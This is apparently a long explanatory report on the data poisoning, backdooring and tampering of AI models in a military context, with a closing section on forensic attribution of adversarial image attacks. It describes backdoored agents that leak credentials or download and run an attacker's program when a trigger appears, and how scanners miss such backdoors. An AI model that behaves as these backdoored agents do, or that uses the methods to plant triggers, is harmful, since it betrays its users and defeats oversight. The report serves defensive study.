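Developers train language models mostly on text collected automatically from the public web, so anyone who can publish a page can try to add to the training data. Much of the research has concerned popular sources such as Wikipedia, and *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites earlier work showing that manipulating them costs little. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) identifies a broader opportunity for attackers in public discussion pages, where strangers can post on somebody else's site. Developers filter what they collect before training on it, so Graf and colleagues built a method for estimating how much planted text gets through. They concluded that these pages are a possible route into training data.

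The supplier's labelled frames don't come from the open web, so the enemy needs a person. Suppose a bribed labeller puts 250 wrong labels into the 5 million frames, and a second person rechecks 1% of all frames, chosen at random. The chance that at least one wrong label is among them is

1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

One wrong label doesn't expose the labeller, because a lorry left unlabelled looks like an honest mistake. The supplier would have to compare error rates between labellers, and 250 errors spread over a year's work may not stand out. Rechecking labels finds nothing if the labels are right and the problem is in the vehicles themselves, as with the red stars in the West Point example.

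An attacker can also publish an altered copy of a popular free model. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes how researchers at ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the model ran inside a coding tool and the trigger appeared, it leaked the project's credentials. Testing a model on arrival may not reveal a backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites an attack in which fine-tuning is itself the trigger, so a supplier could test a base model, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor by training the model on pictures of tanks. That attack was on language models, and a model that detects tanks in images may behave differently.

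The army has to decide whether to trust a model again each time it is updated, and often wants updates too quickly for much testing. An attacker who controls the supplier's update server can replace the model's parameters without poisoning any data, and can send the altered version to a single brigade.

The command post's chatbot also consults documents while it answers. The enemy can plant a false report among them, and because the report contains no instructions, a filter for prompt injection would let it through. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* points out that decision-support software generally works better with more data, which encourages armed forces to mix their own intelligence with commercial and public sources. Forged documents and synthetic images can then appear alongside intercepted messages.

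### The experiment with 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained all four sizes on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. For each combination of model size and data amount, they mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained each version three times, for a total of 72 models.

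The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and the effect was harmless. A model that met the trigger produced gibberish. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at all four sizes, although the largest model had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest model's training data was

250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

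Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned models that were already trained, which is closer to what a defence supplier does. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success, even when the team raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

Summaries of the experiment have gone further than the results. In a short web announcement with the same title as the paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Davies and Gal (2025) wrote that 250 documents can create a backdoor "regardless of model size". ExecutiveGov, previewing a defence conference, changed this to "an LLM of any size". But the largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, and companies sell much larger ones. The number of documents needed stayed constant across a twentyfold range of model sizes, which is a good reason to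 worry about slightly larger models but cannot establish a rule for every model. Anthropic itself wrote that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

Gibberish was also an easy case. The team chose it partly because they could measure it without further training, and they did not test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Anthropic added that the attacker's main difficulty is getting a chosen page into the training data at all, rather than the number of documents, because someone who could guarantee one page could make it longer.

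### Whether later training removes a backdoor

In October 2026 Hu, Hu and colleagues, a team including researchers at Anthropic, tested whether a more harmful backdoor would survive later training on clean data. For *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, they trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text containing poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent, a program that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

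The more effective of their two triggers was any file path containing the word "anthropic". After all the clean training, it worked on 13% of test prompts in the smallest model, 52% in the middle one and 93% in the largest. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts, so a single attempt would succeed less often. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did their ordinary work as well as unpoisoned agents.

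This kind of trigger would suit a state attacker because a path containing the name of a ministry or weapons programme would appear mainly on the machines the attacker wants to reach, without anyone having to plant anything there. The poisoned text is also hard to filter, because the more effective version stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if describing normal software. The other version, which demonstrated the behaviour in imitation conversations, worked on only 3% of prompts in the largest model.

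However, the attacker had to supply far more text than in the gibberish experiment. The 93% result required poisoning 0.1% of the training data, or about 500,000 documents. That is 2,000 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed, though each document was shorter. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts, but they trained only one model this way. A threat model should therefore not assume that 250 documents are generally enough to create a backdoor.

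*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first reports a more reassuring result. Clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, cut a backdoor's success rate from more than 90% to almost zero. The backdoor made models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters answer harmful requests whenever a certain sentence appeared. It was planted by poisoning 2% of the examples that teach refusal, about 90 of them.

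Hu and colleagues used preferences from the same public collection, yet the success rate in their largest model fell only from 92.0% to 91.3%. A likely reason is that the preferences mostly concern refusing harmful requests. Training on them directly counters the backdoor that Sanderson and colleagues planted, but does little about a habit of issuing one particular command. Safety training may therefore fail to remove a backdoor if the behaviour it triggers looks like ordinary work rather than misconduct.

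Sanderson and colleagues also restored their own backdoor by poisoning both stages of training. In the smallest model, about 22 poisoned refusal examples and poison in at most 1% of the preference pairs raised the success rate to nearly 100%. Developers often buy the data for these stages from different contractors. If they audit each contractor separately, they may find two problems that each look negligible.

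### Searching for a hidden trigger

Microsoft researchers built a scanner to detect backdoors in models. It makes a model generate text, which may repeat poisoned examples the model has memorised, and then tests recurring phrases as possible triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with simple backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The largest model had 14 billion parameters.

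Suppose the army thinks there is a 10% chance that its command-post chatbot has a backdoor, and the scanner finds nothing. If the scanner misses 12% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm, the remaining probability is

0.1 × 0.12 / (0.1 × 0.12 + 0.9) ≈ 0.013

The reduction from 10% to about 1% would be useful, but it applies only to the kinds of backdoor that the scanner can find. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a publicly released trigger scanner flagged none of 18 models whose poisoning involved no trigger phrase, although it extracted fragments of the biased content from all 18. A clean scan would leave the army's estimate for such a backdoor at 10%. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor connected with Harry Potter, and only one of 512 generated texts was related to it.

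For the largest of these tests, reported in *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed a defender who has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy for comparison. Three automated search methods never recovered a planted trigger and instead kept finding jailbreaks, which are phrases unrelated to the backdoor that make a model drop its safety rules.

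Testing candidate triggers one by one worked wherever the backdoor was effective. But the researchers had included the real trigger in a list with about 24,000 random tokens, which a real defender could not do. A trigger made from two of those tokens would have 576 million possible combinations, and testing each on 150 prompts would take about 86 billion runs. Hughes and colleagues concluded that no method reliably finds every backdoor. They also found that many backdoored models were unusually easy to jailbreak, which an army could treat as a reason to look more closely.

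These scanners look for words, so they don't apply to a detector whose trigger is a checked tarpaulin.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a collection of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. According to ExecutiveGov, a study in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes it as a coordinated attempt to make AI models reproduce Russian propaganda, and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that popular chatbots cite the network's sites. This is a real operation by people working in a state's interest, on a scale that pranksters are unlikely to attempt.

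Researchers dispute how well it works. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, questioned ten chatbots about false stories the network had spread, and reported that they repeated them about a third of the time. Later that year, a study by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review found that 5% of answers from four chatbots repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, often with a warning. They argued that chatbots refer to such sites mostly when reputable ones have published little on the subject. The two figures measure different things, because NewsGuard based its questions on the network's own stories and phrased some to lead the chatbot on. Its result is better evidence of what a chatbot can be led to repeat than of what an ordinary user will see.

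Neither figure shows that the network has poisoned anyone's training data. A chatbot with web search fetches pages as it answers, so it can cite a site that its developer never trained on. In that case, the developer can solve the problem by blocking the site. If the stories were in the training data, the model could repeat them without a citation even with search switched off, and the developer might have to retrain it.

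An army can tell fairly well whether a chatbot's false claims come from web search or from the model itself by asking the same questions with search on and off. A false claim that appears only with search on probably comes from a retrieved page. One that still appears with search off must come from the model, though the model may have learned it from a news article about the propaganda rather than from the propaganda network's sites. Blocking those sites in the chatbot's search is a sensible precaution for a command post, but it would not affect what the model learned before delivery.

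### Tampering with chips and servers

Altered hardware can make a model give the attacker's answer even if the model itself contains no working backdoor. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) describes HAMLOCK, an attack developed by researchers at the universities of Tennessee and Florida that splits a backdoor between a model and a chip. The model produces only a faint signal in response to the trigger. A hidden circuit in the chip detects that signal and forces the wrong answer.

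On the altered chip, the simplest version of the attack succeeded every time. Without the chip, the same model gave the wrong answer on fewer than 1% of pictures with the trigger, and two standard tools for finding backdoors did not detect one. An army that tests the drone's detector on an office computer could therefore miss the backdoor. But the attacker must corrupt both the model and the chip, and the drone's mass-market processor would be a much harder target than a custom chip from a small design house.

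In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium demonstrated an attack that changed a model's weights on a running data-centre machine built on an Nvidia platform, according to a CNN story carried by Scripps News. The altered model gave a far higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, it told a user with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium says the attack takes less than a minute and the user notices nothing.

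The attacker generally has to be on a network that reaches one of two management components in the data centre, and the operator must have left certain security settings off. Nvidia replied that it had found nothing the industry did not already know, and that strong memory protections can block the attack. Two independent specialists consulted by CNN found the work credible, and one described it as fundamentally the same as other attacks of its type. These accounts are compatible because the attack uses an old weakness for a newly demonstrated purpose, changing one answer on a subject the attacker chooses.

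How much this matters depends on how many data centres leave the protections off, and CNN's report gives no figure. Indirect evidence suggests that some do. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* describes a different memory attack on Nvidia cards that also requires a memory protection to be off, as it was by default. An attacker could also plausibly gain access to the management components. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's own security team found 18 vulnerabilities in the software of one such component and built nine working exploits. Eclypsium's *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026) advertises a monitoring product for this layer, so the company has a commercial interest in the subject.

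Shared machines add another risk. iTnews' *Researchers demo AI-crippling GPUHammer attack* describes how researchers wrecked a model's accuracy by disturbing graphics memory, and notes that cloud customers often share the same processor. A sudden drop in a model's overall performance is easier to notice than errors confined to one subject, such as Taiwan.

Data-centre attacks matter more for the command post's chatbot and the supplier's training servers than for the drone in flight.

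### A proposal to poison opponents' data

In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, proposes that the United States secretly corrupt the training data of opponents' military models so that, for example, their drones misidentify American vehicles. Conti wrote the article in a personal capacity while a graduate student at the Army's law school, and it is not evidence that the government has adopted the idea.

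Conti's legal argument relies on Title 50 of the US Code, which covers covert action, meaning operations abroad that the government does not intend to acknowledge. Such an operation requires a formal finding by the president and notice to Congress. Conti proposes that an intelligence agency lead it with technical help from the Pentagon, an arrangement he compares to the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. He also cites a Pentagon manual on intelligence activities, but acknowledges that it defines no specific cyber techniques. Because altering a foreign model is different from studying it, his case depends mostly on the president's finding.

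A finding settles whether the operation is legal only under American law. An agent who corrupts data in a foreign laboratory would still break that country's laws, and the operation could also breach international law. Conti accepts that the law of armed conflict does not bind such operations in peacetime, but would apply its principles as policy. Under that policy, planners would poison only models with a military purpose and design triggers that work only in clearly military situations.

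A backdoor that makes an enemy detector overlook American lorries is close to camouflage, but one that makes it mistake other vehicles for American ones could direct fire at whoever is driving them. Homeland Security Newswire warns that an operation meant only to fool a targeting system may lead to economic loss, civilian harm and possibly escalation. A recent error shows how escalation could happen. In spring 2026 an American military analyst got false information from a chatbot that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear components, and according to Scripps News the US military almost boarded the ship. Nobody has suggested that anyone tampered with that chatbot, but tampering could have had the same effect.

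The practical objections are at least as serious. Conti concedes that corrupted pictures make misidentification more likely but do not guarantee it, and that an opponent may keep using a damaged model and blame the United States if the model then kills civilians. An opponent could do this even when its own engineers were at fault, and a known American poisoning programme would make the accusation more believable. Poisoned public data could also end up in American and allied models, because their developers collect the same pages.

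Conti thinks the surest route is a compromised engineer on the opponent's side. He supports recruiting such people by noting that over 90% of Chinese doctoral students in AI who come to the United States stay there. If anything, this figure counts against his plan, because those who stay are not working in Chinese laboratories. His prediction that opponents would try the same methods is more convincing, particularly since he thinks the United States is especially exposed by its use of open, commercial and foreign data.

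### Where a state has a real advantage

Publishing a backdoored model requires little more than a rented processor, so finding one is almost no evidence that a state was involved. An altered chip is stronger evidence, because altering one requires access to a factory, a designer or a shipment, and a way to keep the people there quiet. States can compel companies and intercept shipments, while few criminal groups could do either or would profit from it.

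Several routes are open to both criminals and states. Criminals break into data centres too, but they would struggle to make money by changing a model's answers about Taiwan, so an attack with that effect may point to a state even when the method of access does not. Similarly, a criminal can bribe one labeller, but an intelligence service is much better placed to put people in two contractors and wait for data from both to reach the same model.

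| Route | A state's advantage over a criminal group | What the defender should record |
|---|---|---|
| Public web data | Small; a state can pay for volume over years | The collected text, with each page's address and date |
| Labelling contractors | Large if the attack needs people at two firms | Who labelled and who rechecked each item, and when |
| Downloaded base models | Almost none | Source, date, signature and a sealed copy |
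| Updates | Moderate; criminals also break into suppliers | Every version, who approved it and which machines received it |
| Retrieved documents | Moderate at the front, small online | The original document, how it arrived and the chatbot's log |
| Servers | Moderate; the aim may be more telling than the access | Management logins, security settings and firmware versions |
| Chips | Large | Serial numbers, shipping records and some untouched spares |

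### Records to keep before anything goes wrong

A defender cannot create these records after an attack. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners recommended in 2025 that organisations verify the provenance of data (where it came from and who has handled it) as they collect it. For the drone, every labelled frame needs an entry with its source, its labeller, the date and a hash (a short code computed from the file, which changes if the file does). At 1 kilobyte per entry, the records for 5 million frames would take up only 5 gigabytes. Researchers have methods for tracing a model's bad behaviour to particular training examples, but a defender can use them to find a person only if someone recorded who supplied those examples.

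A developer can sign a model file cryptographically so that the recipient can check that nobody has changed it since. In joint guidance reported by Help Net Security, Microsoft and Nvidia advise checking the signature before testing how a model behaves, and recording any unsigned model as an open risk. A signature check would have exposed a doctored copy of Qwen that claimed to be the original. It would not expose a backdoor that a bribed employee of the supplier added before signing, because the signature would still be valid. A signature on a stored file also does not protect the copy in a server's memory, which is the copy that Eclypsium changed.

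Access logs fill part of this gap by showing who could have made a change. They should go to a machine where the supplier's administrators cannot edit them, because an intruder with administrator rights would otherwise delete them. The army should also keep them for years, well beyond the 90 days that American contracts require for images of affected computers. Commercial chatbots are harder to investigate, because the developer holds the training data and might not show it to anyone. The army can at least require the developer by contract to preserve the data and logs for each version and open them to investigators after an incident.

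Investigators can locate a fault by replaying the drone's recorded footage if they have a sealed copy of the detector and an untouched spare processor. Suppose the drone missed a lorry with a checked tarpaulin. If the sealed copy also misses it on the spare processor, the fault was already in the model when the supplier delivered it. If the sealed copy finds the lorry on the spare processor but misses it on the drone's own, the investigators should examine the chip and everyone who handled its shipment. If it finds the lorry on both, someone may have changed the parameters after delivery, and the investigators should check the update records.

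## Recovering the attacker's tools from the attack itself

Replaying the drone's footage through a sealed copy of the detector can show where a fault lies, but not whether anyone caused it on purpose. Investigators have to establish whether the fault was deliberate before they look for an attacker's tools, because a model's ordinary mistake can look exactly like the result of an attack.

### Whether there was an attack at all

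One such mistake, by a chatbot, almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship. The chatbot misidentified the ship's cargo for an analyst, and the resulting intelligence report circulated across the American military during the war with Iran, according to CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Aircraft were already in the air when officials discovered the error and cancelled the operation. The account comes from four anonymous sources, and US Central Command did not immediately comment on it, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

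The analyst worked for Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii and had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* relays that the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts to reach its conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. This may have made things worse, because a claim in that format looks as if it has passed the usual checks.

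Nobody has suggested tampering, but a forged manifest, a hidden instruction in one of the documents or a poisoned model could have produced the same false report. To rule these out, an investigator would need the analyst's questions, every document the chatbot read and the exact version of the model. CNN's sources left it unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product.

With those records, the investigator can ask the question again. Chatbots vary their answers, so one repetition proves little. Suppose the false claim comes back in about 30% of runs with all the documents present, and never in 20 runs without the manifest. If the manifest made no difference, the chance of 20 correct answers in a row would be

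0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008

The manifest therefore contributed to the error. That wouldn't prove it was forged, because an honest document that described the cargo ambiguously could also mislead a chatbot. The investigator would have to look for hidden text in the file and find out who wrote it and how it reached the analyst.

### Why most alarms are false

For images, a more automatic approach is to have a second model check each picture for signs of tampering. Even if this model catches nearly every attack, almost all of its alarms can be false.

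Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021) addressed the same problem as DARPA's programme for recovering attackers' toolchains in *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*. They took photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and used two algorithms, FGSM and PGD, at various strengths to attack two free image-recognition networks, VGG16 and ResNet50. They then trained a classifier to sort pictures into 13 groups, one for clean pictures and 12 for different combinations of algorithm, settings and attacked network.

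The version that detected attacks best received a co-occurrence matrix instead of the picture itself. This is a table of how often each pair of brightness values appears side by side. In a patch of plain sky where every pixel is 100, the only pair is 100 beside 100. If FGSM shifts each pixel up or down by 2, the patch contains four kinds of pair, made from 98 and 102. Neighbouring pixels in a clean photograph usually have similar values, so the extra spread is a sign of tampering. Goebel and colleagues made separate tables for horizontal and vertical neighbours in each of the three colours.

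This classifier flagged 5.9% of clean pictures and caught 99.8% of attacked ones, averaged over the 12 kinds of attack. Suppose that one input in 10,000 is an attack. The share of alarms that are real is then

0.998 × 1 / (0.998 × 1 + 0.059 × 9,999) ≈ 0.0017

or about one in 600. If the drone passed one frame a second to the classifier, analysts would get some 212 false alarms in every hour of flight, and they would soon stop reading them. For half of the alarms to be real, the classifier could flag only about 0.01% of clean pictures. Waiting for several alarms in a row helps less than one might hope, because successive frames show the same road and whatever caused one false alarm will probably cause the next.

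The label on an alarm also helps an analyst judge whether the alarm is real. Nearly nine in ten of the false alarms had the label of the weakest FGSM attack, which changes each pixel by a single step of brightness. Only about 0.3% of clean pictures received a PGD label. An analyst should therefore take a PGD alarm more seriously, but if one input in 10,000 were a PGD attack, there would still be about 30 false PGD alarms for each real one.

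Prior suspicion makes a much bigger difference. Say a patrol has seen a column that the drone missed, and the army thinks it equally likely that someone tampered with the image and that the detector just failed. If the classifier flags the footage, the probability of an attack rises to

0.5 × 0.998 / (0.5 × 0.998 + 0.5 × 0.059) ≈ 0.94

So a classifier like this is far more useful for examining a known failure than for screening all of the drone's video. Even the 94% figure assumes that the attack resembles those in the training set and that drone video behaves like resized photographs. Goebel and colleagues tested neither assumption on a battlefield.

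### Isolating the perturbation

Once investigators believe an attack took place, they want to separate the perturbation from the underlying image. If they have both versions, as when someone has altered a file in an archive and a clean backup exists, they can subtract the original x from the altered image x'. In the drone's case there is no original, because the camera only recorded the lorry with the panel on it.

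Investigators then have to estimate the perturbation from the altered image alone. Besides the co-occurrence matrix, Goebel and colleagues tried a Laplacian filter, which replaces each pixel with the sum of its eight neighbours minus eight times its own value. In a patch of sky where every pixel is 100, the result is 800 − 800 = 0, so the background disappears. If FGSM raises a pixel and four of its neighbours to 102 and lowers the other four to 98, the neighbours still add up to 800, but eight times the pixel's value is now 816. The filter therefore turns a change of 2 into an output of 800 − 816 = −16.

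The filter also responds strongly to real detail. Gravel, leaves and the edges of a lorry all produce large values, which can hide a small perturbation. Perturbations are easiest to recover from smooth surfaces, but these are rare on a front line.

Guo, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Attribution of Adversarial Attacks via Multi-Task Learning*, used a neural network for more of this work. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it, on clean and altered pictures to help separate the perturbation from the background. Another part of their system examines the whole altered picture, in case the separation discards something useful.

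A recovered panel seems to make this step unnecessary, since the laboratory has the pattern itself. But both teams, like the earlier study at MITRE, altered whole digital pictures and fed them directly to models that name the main object in a photograph. None of them printed anything or attacked models that draw boxes around objects. Their results are the best guide to how much an attack reveals about its tools, but they were obtained under much easier conditions than those for a panel on a lorry.

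### Classifying the algorithm

In *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (2021), Dotter, Xie and colleagues at MITRE trained a small neural network to recognise which attack algorithm had altered a picture. They believed theirs was the first study of the question. They ran three attacks, FGSM, C&W and DeepFool, on three networks (AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50), and kept only the pictures that had fooled the network. DeepFool looks for the nearest point at which the model's answer would change, and moves the picture just past it.

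The attacks came in versions that measure the size of a perturbation differently. An L2 attack limits the overall change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. An L∞ attack limits the largest change to any single pixel. The table gives the share of pictures that the classifier labelled correctly when all three attacks were L2 versions. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs, and guessing would have been right 33% of the time.

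| Network attacked | C&W | DeepFool | FGSM | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 62% | 48% | 97% | 70% |
| VGG16 | 30% | 83% | 97% | 70% |
| ResNet50 | 57% | 78% | 99% | 78% |

Much of the overall accuracy comes from identifying FGSM. C&W and DeepFool both search for the smallest change that fools the model, so their traces are easier to confuse with each other. With L∞ versions of FGSM and DeepFool, overall accuracy fell to between 50% and 58%.

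The effect was reversed on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The classifier was right 66 to 78% of the time with the L2 versions and at least 99% of the time with the L∞ versions. Dotter and colleagues could not explain the difference between the two collections. A laboratory therefore can't assume that an accuracy measured on one kind of picture holds for another.

It is also unclear what the classifier had learned. If one algorithm usually makes larger perturbations than another, a classifier could score well just by measuring their size. The MITRE team tried to check this by comparing only perturbations of similar size, but this left too few examples of some attacks to draw a conclusion. This matters because an attacker can make a perturbation larger or smaller by changing a setting, and a classifier that depended on size would then give the wrong algorithm.

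Later experiments reported much higher accuracy. The co-occurrence classifier achieved a mean average precision of 97.8% at distinguishing clean pictures, FGSM attacks and PGD attacks. Guo and colleagues used ImageNet pictures and combined three algorithms with five source networks, giving 15 possible answers. Their text gives an average accuracy of 95.78%, but their table gives 97.90%. The table's figure is the one to use because its individual entries average to 97.90%.

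The rise from about 70% to about 98% reflects easier tests as well as a better method. An ImageNet picture at the size Guo and colleagues used has 49 times as many pixels as one from CIFAR-10, so it contains far more of the pattern. Their weakest FGSM and PGD attacks could change each pixel by 10/255, five times the change that defeated the linear detector in the introductory example, and their strongest could change it by 200/255. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed would have no reason to make changes nearly that large.

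### Inferring the source model

Knowing the algorithm helps an engineer, but the army's biggest decision was whether to withdraw the detector, and that depends on which model the attacker used to build the attack. A gradient reflects how one particular network responds to each pixel, so in principle a perturbation computed from it contains traces of that network.

In the MITRE study, a classifier choosing between the three networks was right 50 to 83% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 84 to 100% on MNIST, depending on the attack. These were the best results for each attack rather than averages.

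The confusion tables published by Goebel and colleagues show a risk for any laboratory that relies on a single method. Adding up all the labels for each network gives the share of attacks that each version of the classifier traced to the right network.

| What the classifier received | Weakest FGSM attack, made on VGG16 | Strongest PGD attack, made on ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| The picture itself | 74% | 100% |
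| Laplacian filter | 71% | 38% |
| Co-occurrence matrix | 24% | 99% |

The co-occurrence version was the best at detecting attacks, but it attributed three quarters of the weakest VGG16 attacks to ResNet50. The Laplacian version attributed most of the strongest ResNet50 attacks to VGG16. Both filters remove information, and some of it evidently identifies the source. A laboratory should run all three versions and treat disagreement as a reason to withhold an answer.

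Similar networks are harder to tell apart. Guo and colleagues plotted what their classifier had learned and found that attacks made on VGG16 and VGG19, two networks of nearly the same design, partly overlapped. This is a problem for the drone's owners because the supplier probably made the detector by fine-tuning a public model, so the stolen detector and the public one would have the same design and differ only in their parameters. All of these classifiers distinguish networks that differ in design or were trained separately, and none of the teams tested whether theirs could tell a public network from a fine-tuned copy. No experiment described here supports the earlier calculation's assumption that a laboratory test for a leak would be right 80% of the time.

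Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, tried to describe the source network instead of naming it. They called this model parsing. They built 135 networks that varied in four properties: the general design, the size of the filters that scan the picture, the function each neuron applies to its input, and the share of parameters set to zero. They then trained a classifier to infer each property from seven types of attack. It could do so when the test attacks had the same settings as the training attacks, but was less accurate when the settings changed.

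A description is more useful than a name when the attacker has built a private network that no laboratory has seen. It also helps with transfer attacks, because the attacker computes the perturbation on the surrogate and the traces in it therefore belong to the surrogate. Yao and colleagues showed that their method could recover the surrogate's properties from such attacks. If a panel's pattern appeared to come from a network with a different design from the drone's detector, this would be evidence against a leak. If the designs matched, the army would learn much less, because the public base model also has that design.

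A simpler check requires no trained classifier. The laboratory can show the pattern to the drone's detector and to every public model the attacker might have used, and see which one the pattern fools most thoroughly. The result is easiest to interpret when one model stands out, and it is of little use if the attacker designed the pattern to work on several.

### Estimating the settings

Unusual settings can help to connect two incidents, but the settings are also the hardest part of the tool to recover.

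Dotter and colleagues tested whether their classifier could identify which of three settings each attack had used. It did about as well as guessing in 9 of the 30 combinations of attack, network and dataset. These combinations involved both versions of DeepFool on CIFAR-10 and L∞ FGSM on MNIST. In the other 21, its accuracy ranged from 42% to 100%. The team suggested that it failed on FGSM because the settings changed only the strength of the perturbation. That explanation is incomplete, because the classifier was 67 to 70% accurate on the same attack on CIFAR-10.

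Guo and colleagues made the task much harder by allowing 20 settings for each of their 15 combinations, giving 300 possible answers. On ImageNet, the classifier got the whole combination right for 94% of FGSM pictures, 63% of PGD pictures and 26% of C&W pictures. On MNIST, its accuracy for C&W was only 13%.

These results make sense given how the attacks work. FGSM shifts most pixels by exactly ε, so anyone who isolates the perturbation can read ε almost directly from it. For C&W, the setting that varied was the confidence with which the model must give the wrong answer, which affects the pixels only indirectly. Even so, 26% is well above the 5% expected from guessing among 20 settings with the algorithm and network already known.

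Treating each combination as a separate answer soon becomes impractical, because five algorithms, eight networks and 20 settings make 800 answers, each needing its own training pictures. Guo and colleagues therefore designed a system that identifies the algorithm and the network separately and estimates the setting as a number. This also accounts for 20/255 being closer to 30/255 than to 200/255, which a list of unrelated answers ignores.

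Goebel and colleagues had already estimated settings as numbers, by taking an average weighted by the classifier's outputs:

P = Σ (Pᵢ × yᵢ) / Σ yᵢ

Here Pᵢ is a setting from the training set and yᵢ is the classifier's score for it. If the classifier scores a step size of 1 at 0.75 and a step size of 3 at 0.25, the estimate is 1.5. The method can estimate values that were not in the training set, but only if they lie between the lowest and highest values in it.

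Its typical error for PGD's step size was between 0.54 and 0.68, depending on the filter. The true values were 1, 2 and 3, so someone who always answered 2 would have had a typical error of 0.82, and the method was a real improvement. For the number of steps, which was 8, 12 or 16, the best error was 3.42. Someone who always answered 12 would have had an error of

√((4² + 0² + 4²) / 3) ≈ 3.27

assuming that each value occurred equally often. The classifier was thus slightly worse than a constant guess. An investigator could give some weight to its estimate of the step size, but should ignore the number of steps.

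### Giving each drone its own copy

A defender can make the investigators' task easier by preparing for it. The army can install slightly different copies of its detector on its drones, so that an attack computed on one copy carries a trace of that copy.

Shumailov, Gao and colleagues proposed a system of this kind in *Sitatapatra* (2019). It uses a secret key, as in cryptography, to make each copy of a network behave a little differently inside. The main purpose was to stop an attack prepared on one device from working on others. The system can also detect many attempts to transfer an attack, and typically trace the attack to the device where the attacker developed it.

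In *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example* (2023), Cheng, Min and colleagues studied how a company that supplies copies of a model to many customers could identify which copy one customer used to prepare an attack on the others. The company gives each copy a random mask over the pixels, which serves as a watermark. Cheng and colleagues developed one method for tracing the copy when the original picture is available and another for when it is not.

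A simplified example shows why a mask leaves a trace. Suppose pictures have 10,000 pixels and each copy ignores its own secret, random set of 100. Changing an ignored pixel has no effect on that copy's answer, so the gradient for that pixel is zero and FGSM doesn't change it. The investigator subtracts the original picture from the attacked one and looks for a copy whose 100 ignored pixels are all unchanged. Two random sets of 100 would have only about one pixel in common, so another copy is very unlikely to match by chance.

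In the drone example, such a match could bring tool attribution close to operator attribution. If the trace came from the copy on a drone that came down in March, the army would know which wreck the parameters were taken from, and probably which enemy unit had collected the wreck. If the trace came from a master version that only the supplier held, the army should look for a thief at the supplier.

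The army would have to keep the list of masks secret and test every copy before it flies. It would also have to worry about an enemy who holds several copies. An attack computed on the average of two copies changes the pixels that only one of them ignores, which blurs both traces. With 20 drones lost each month and a 5% chance of extracting the parameters from each, the probability that the enemy has at least two copies after three months is

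1 − 0.95⁶⁰ − 60 × 0.05 × 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.81

Printing is a further obstacle, because a mask made of single pixels would not survive in a printed pattern that the camera sees from a new height and angle each time. Marked copies are better suited to models that receive digital files directly, such as an image recognition service at the command post.

### Tracing poisoned training examples

A poisoned model contains no perturbation to isolate. The evidence is somewhere in the training set, among millions of innocent examples.

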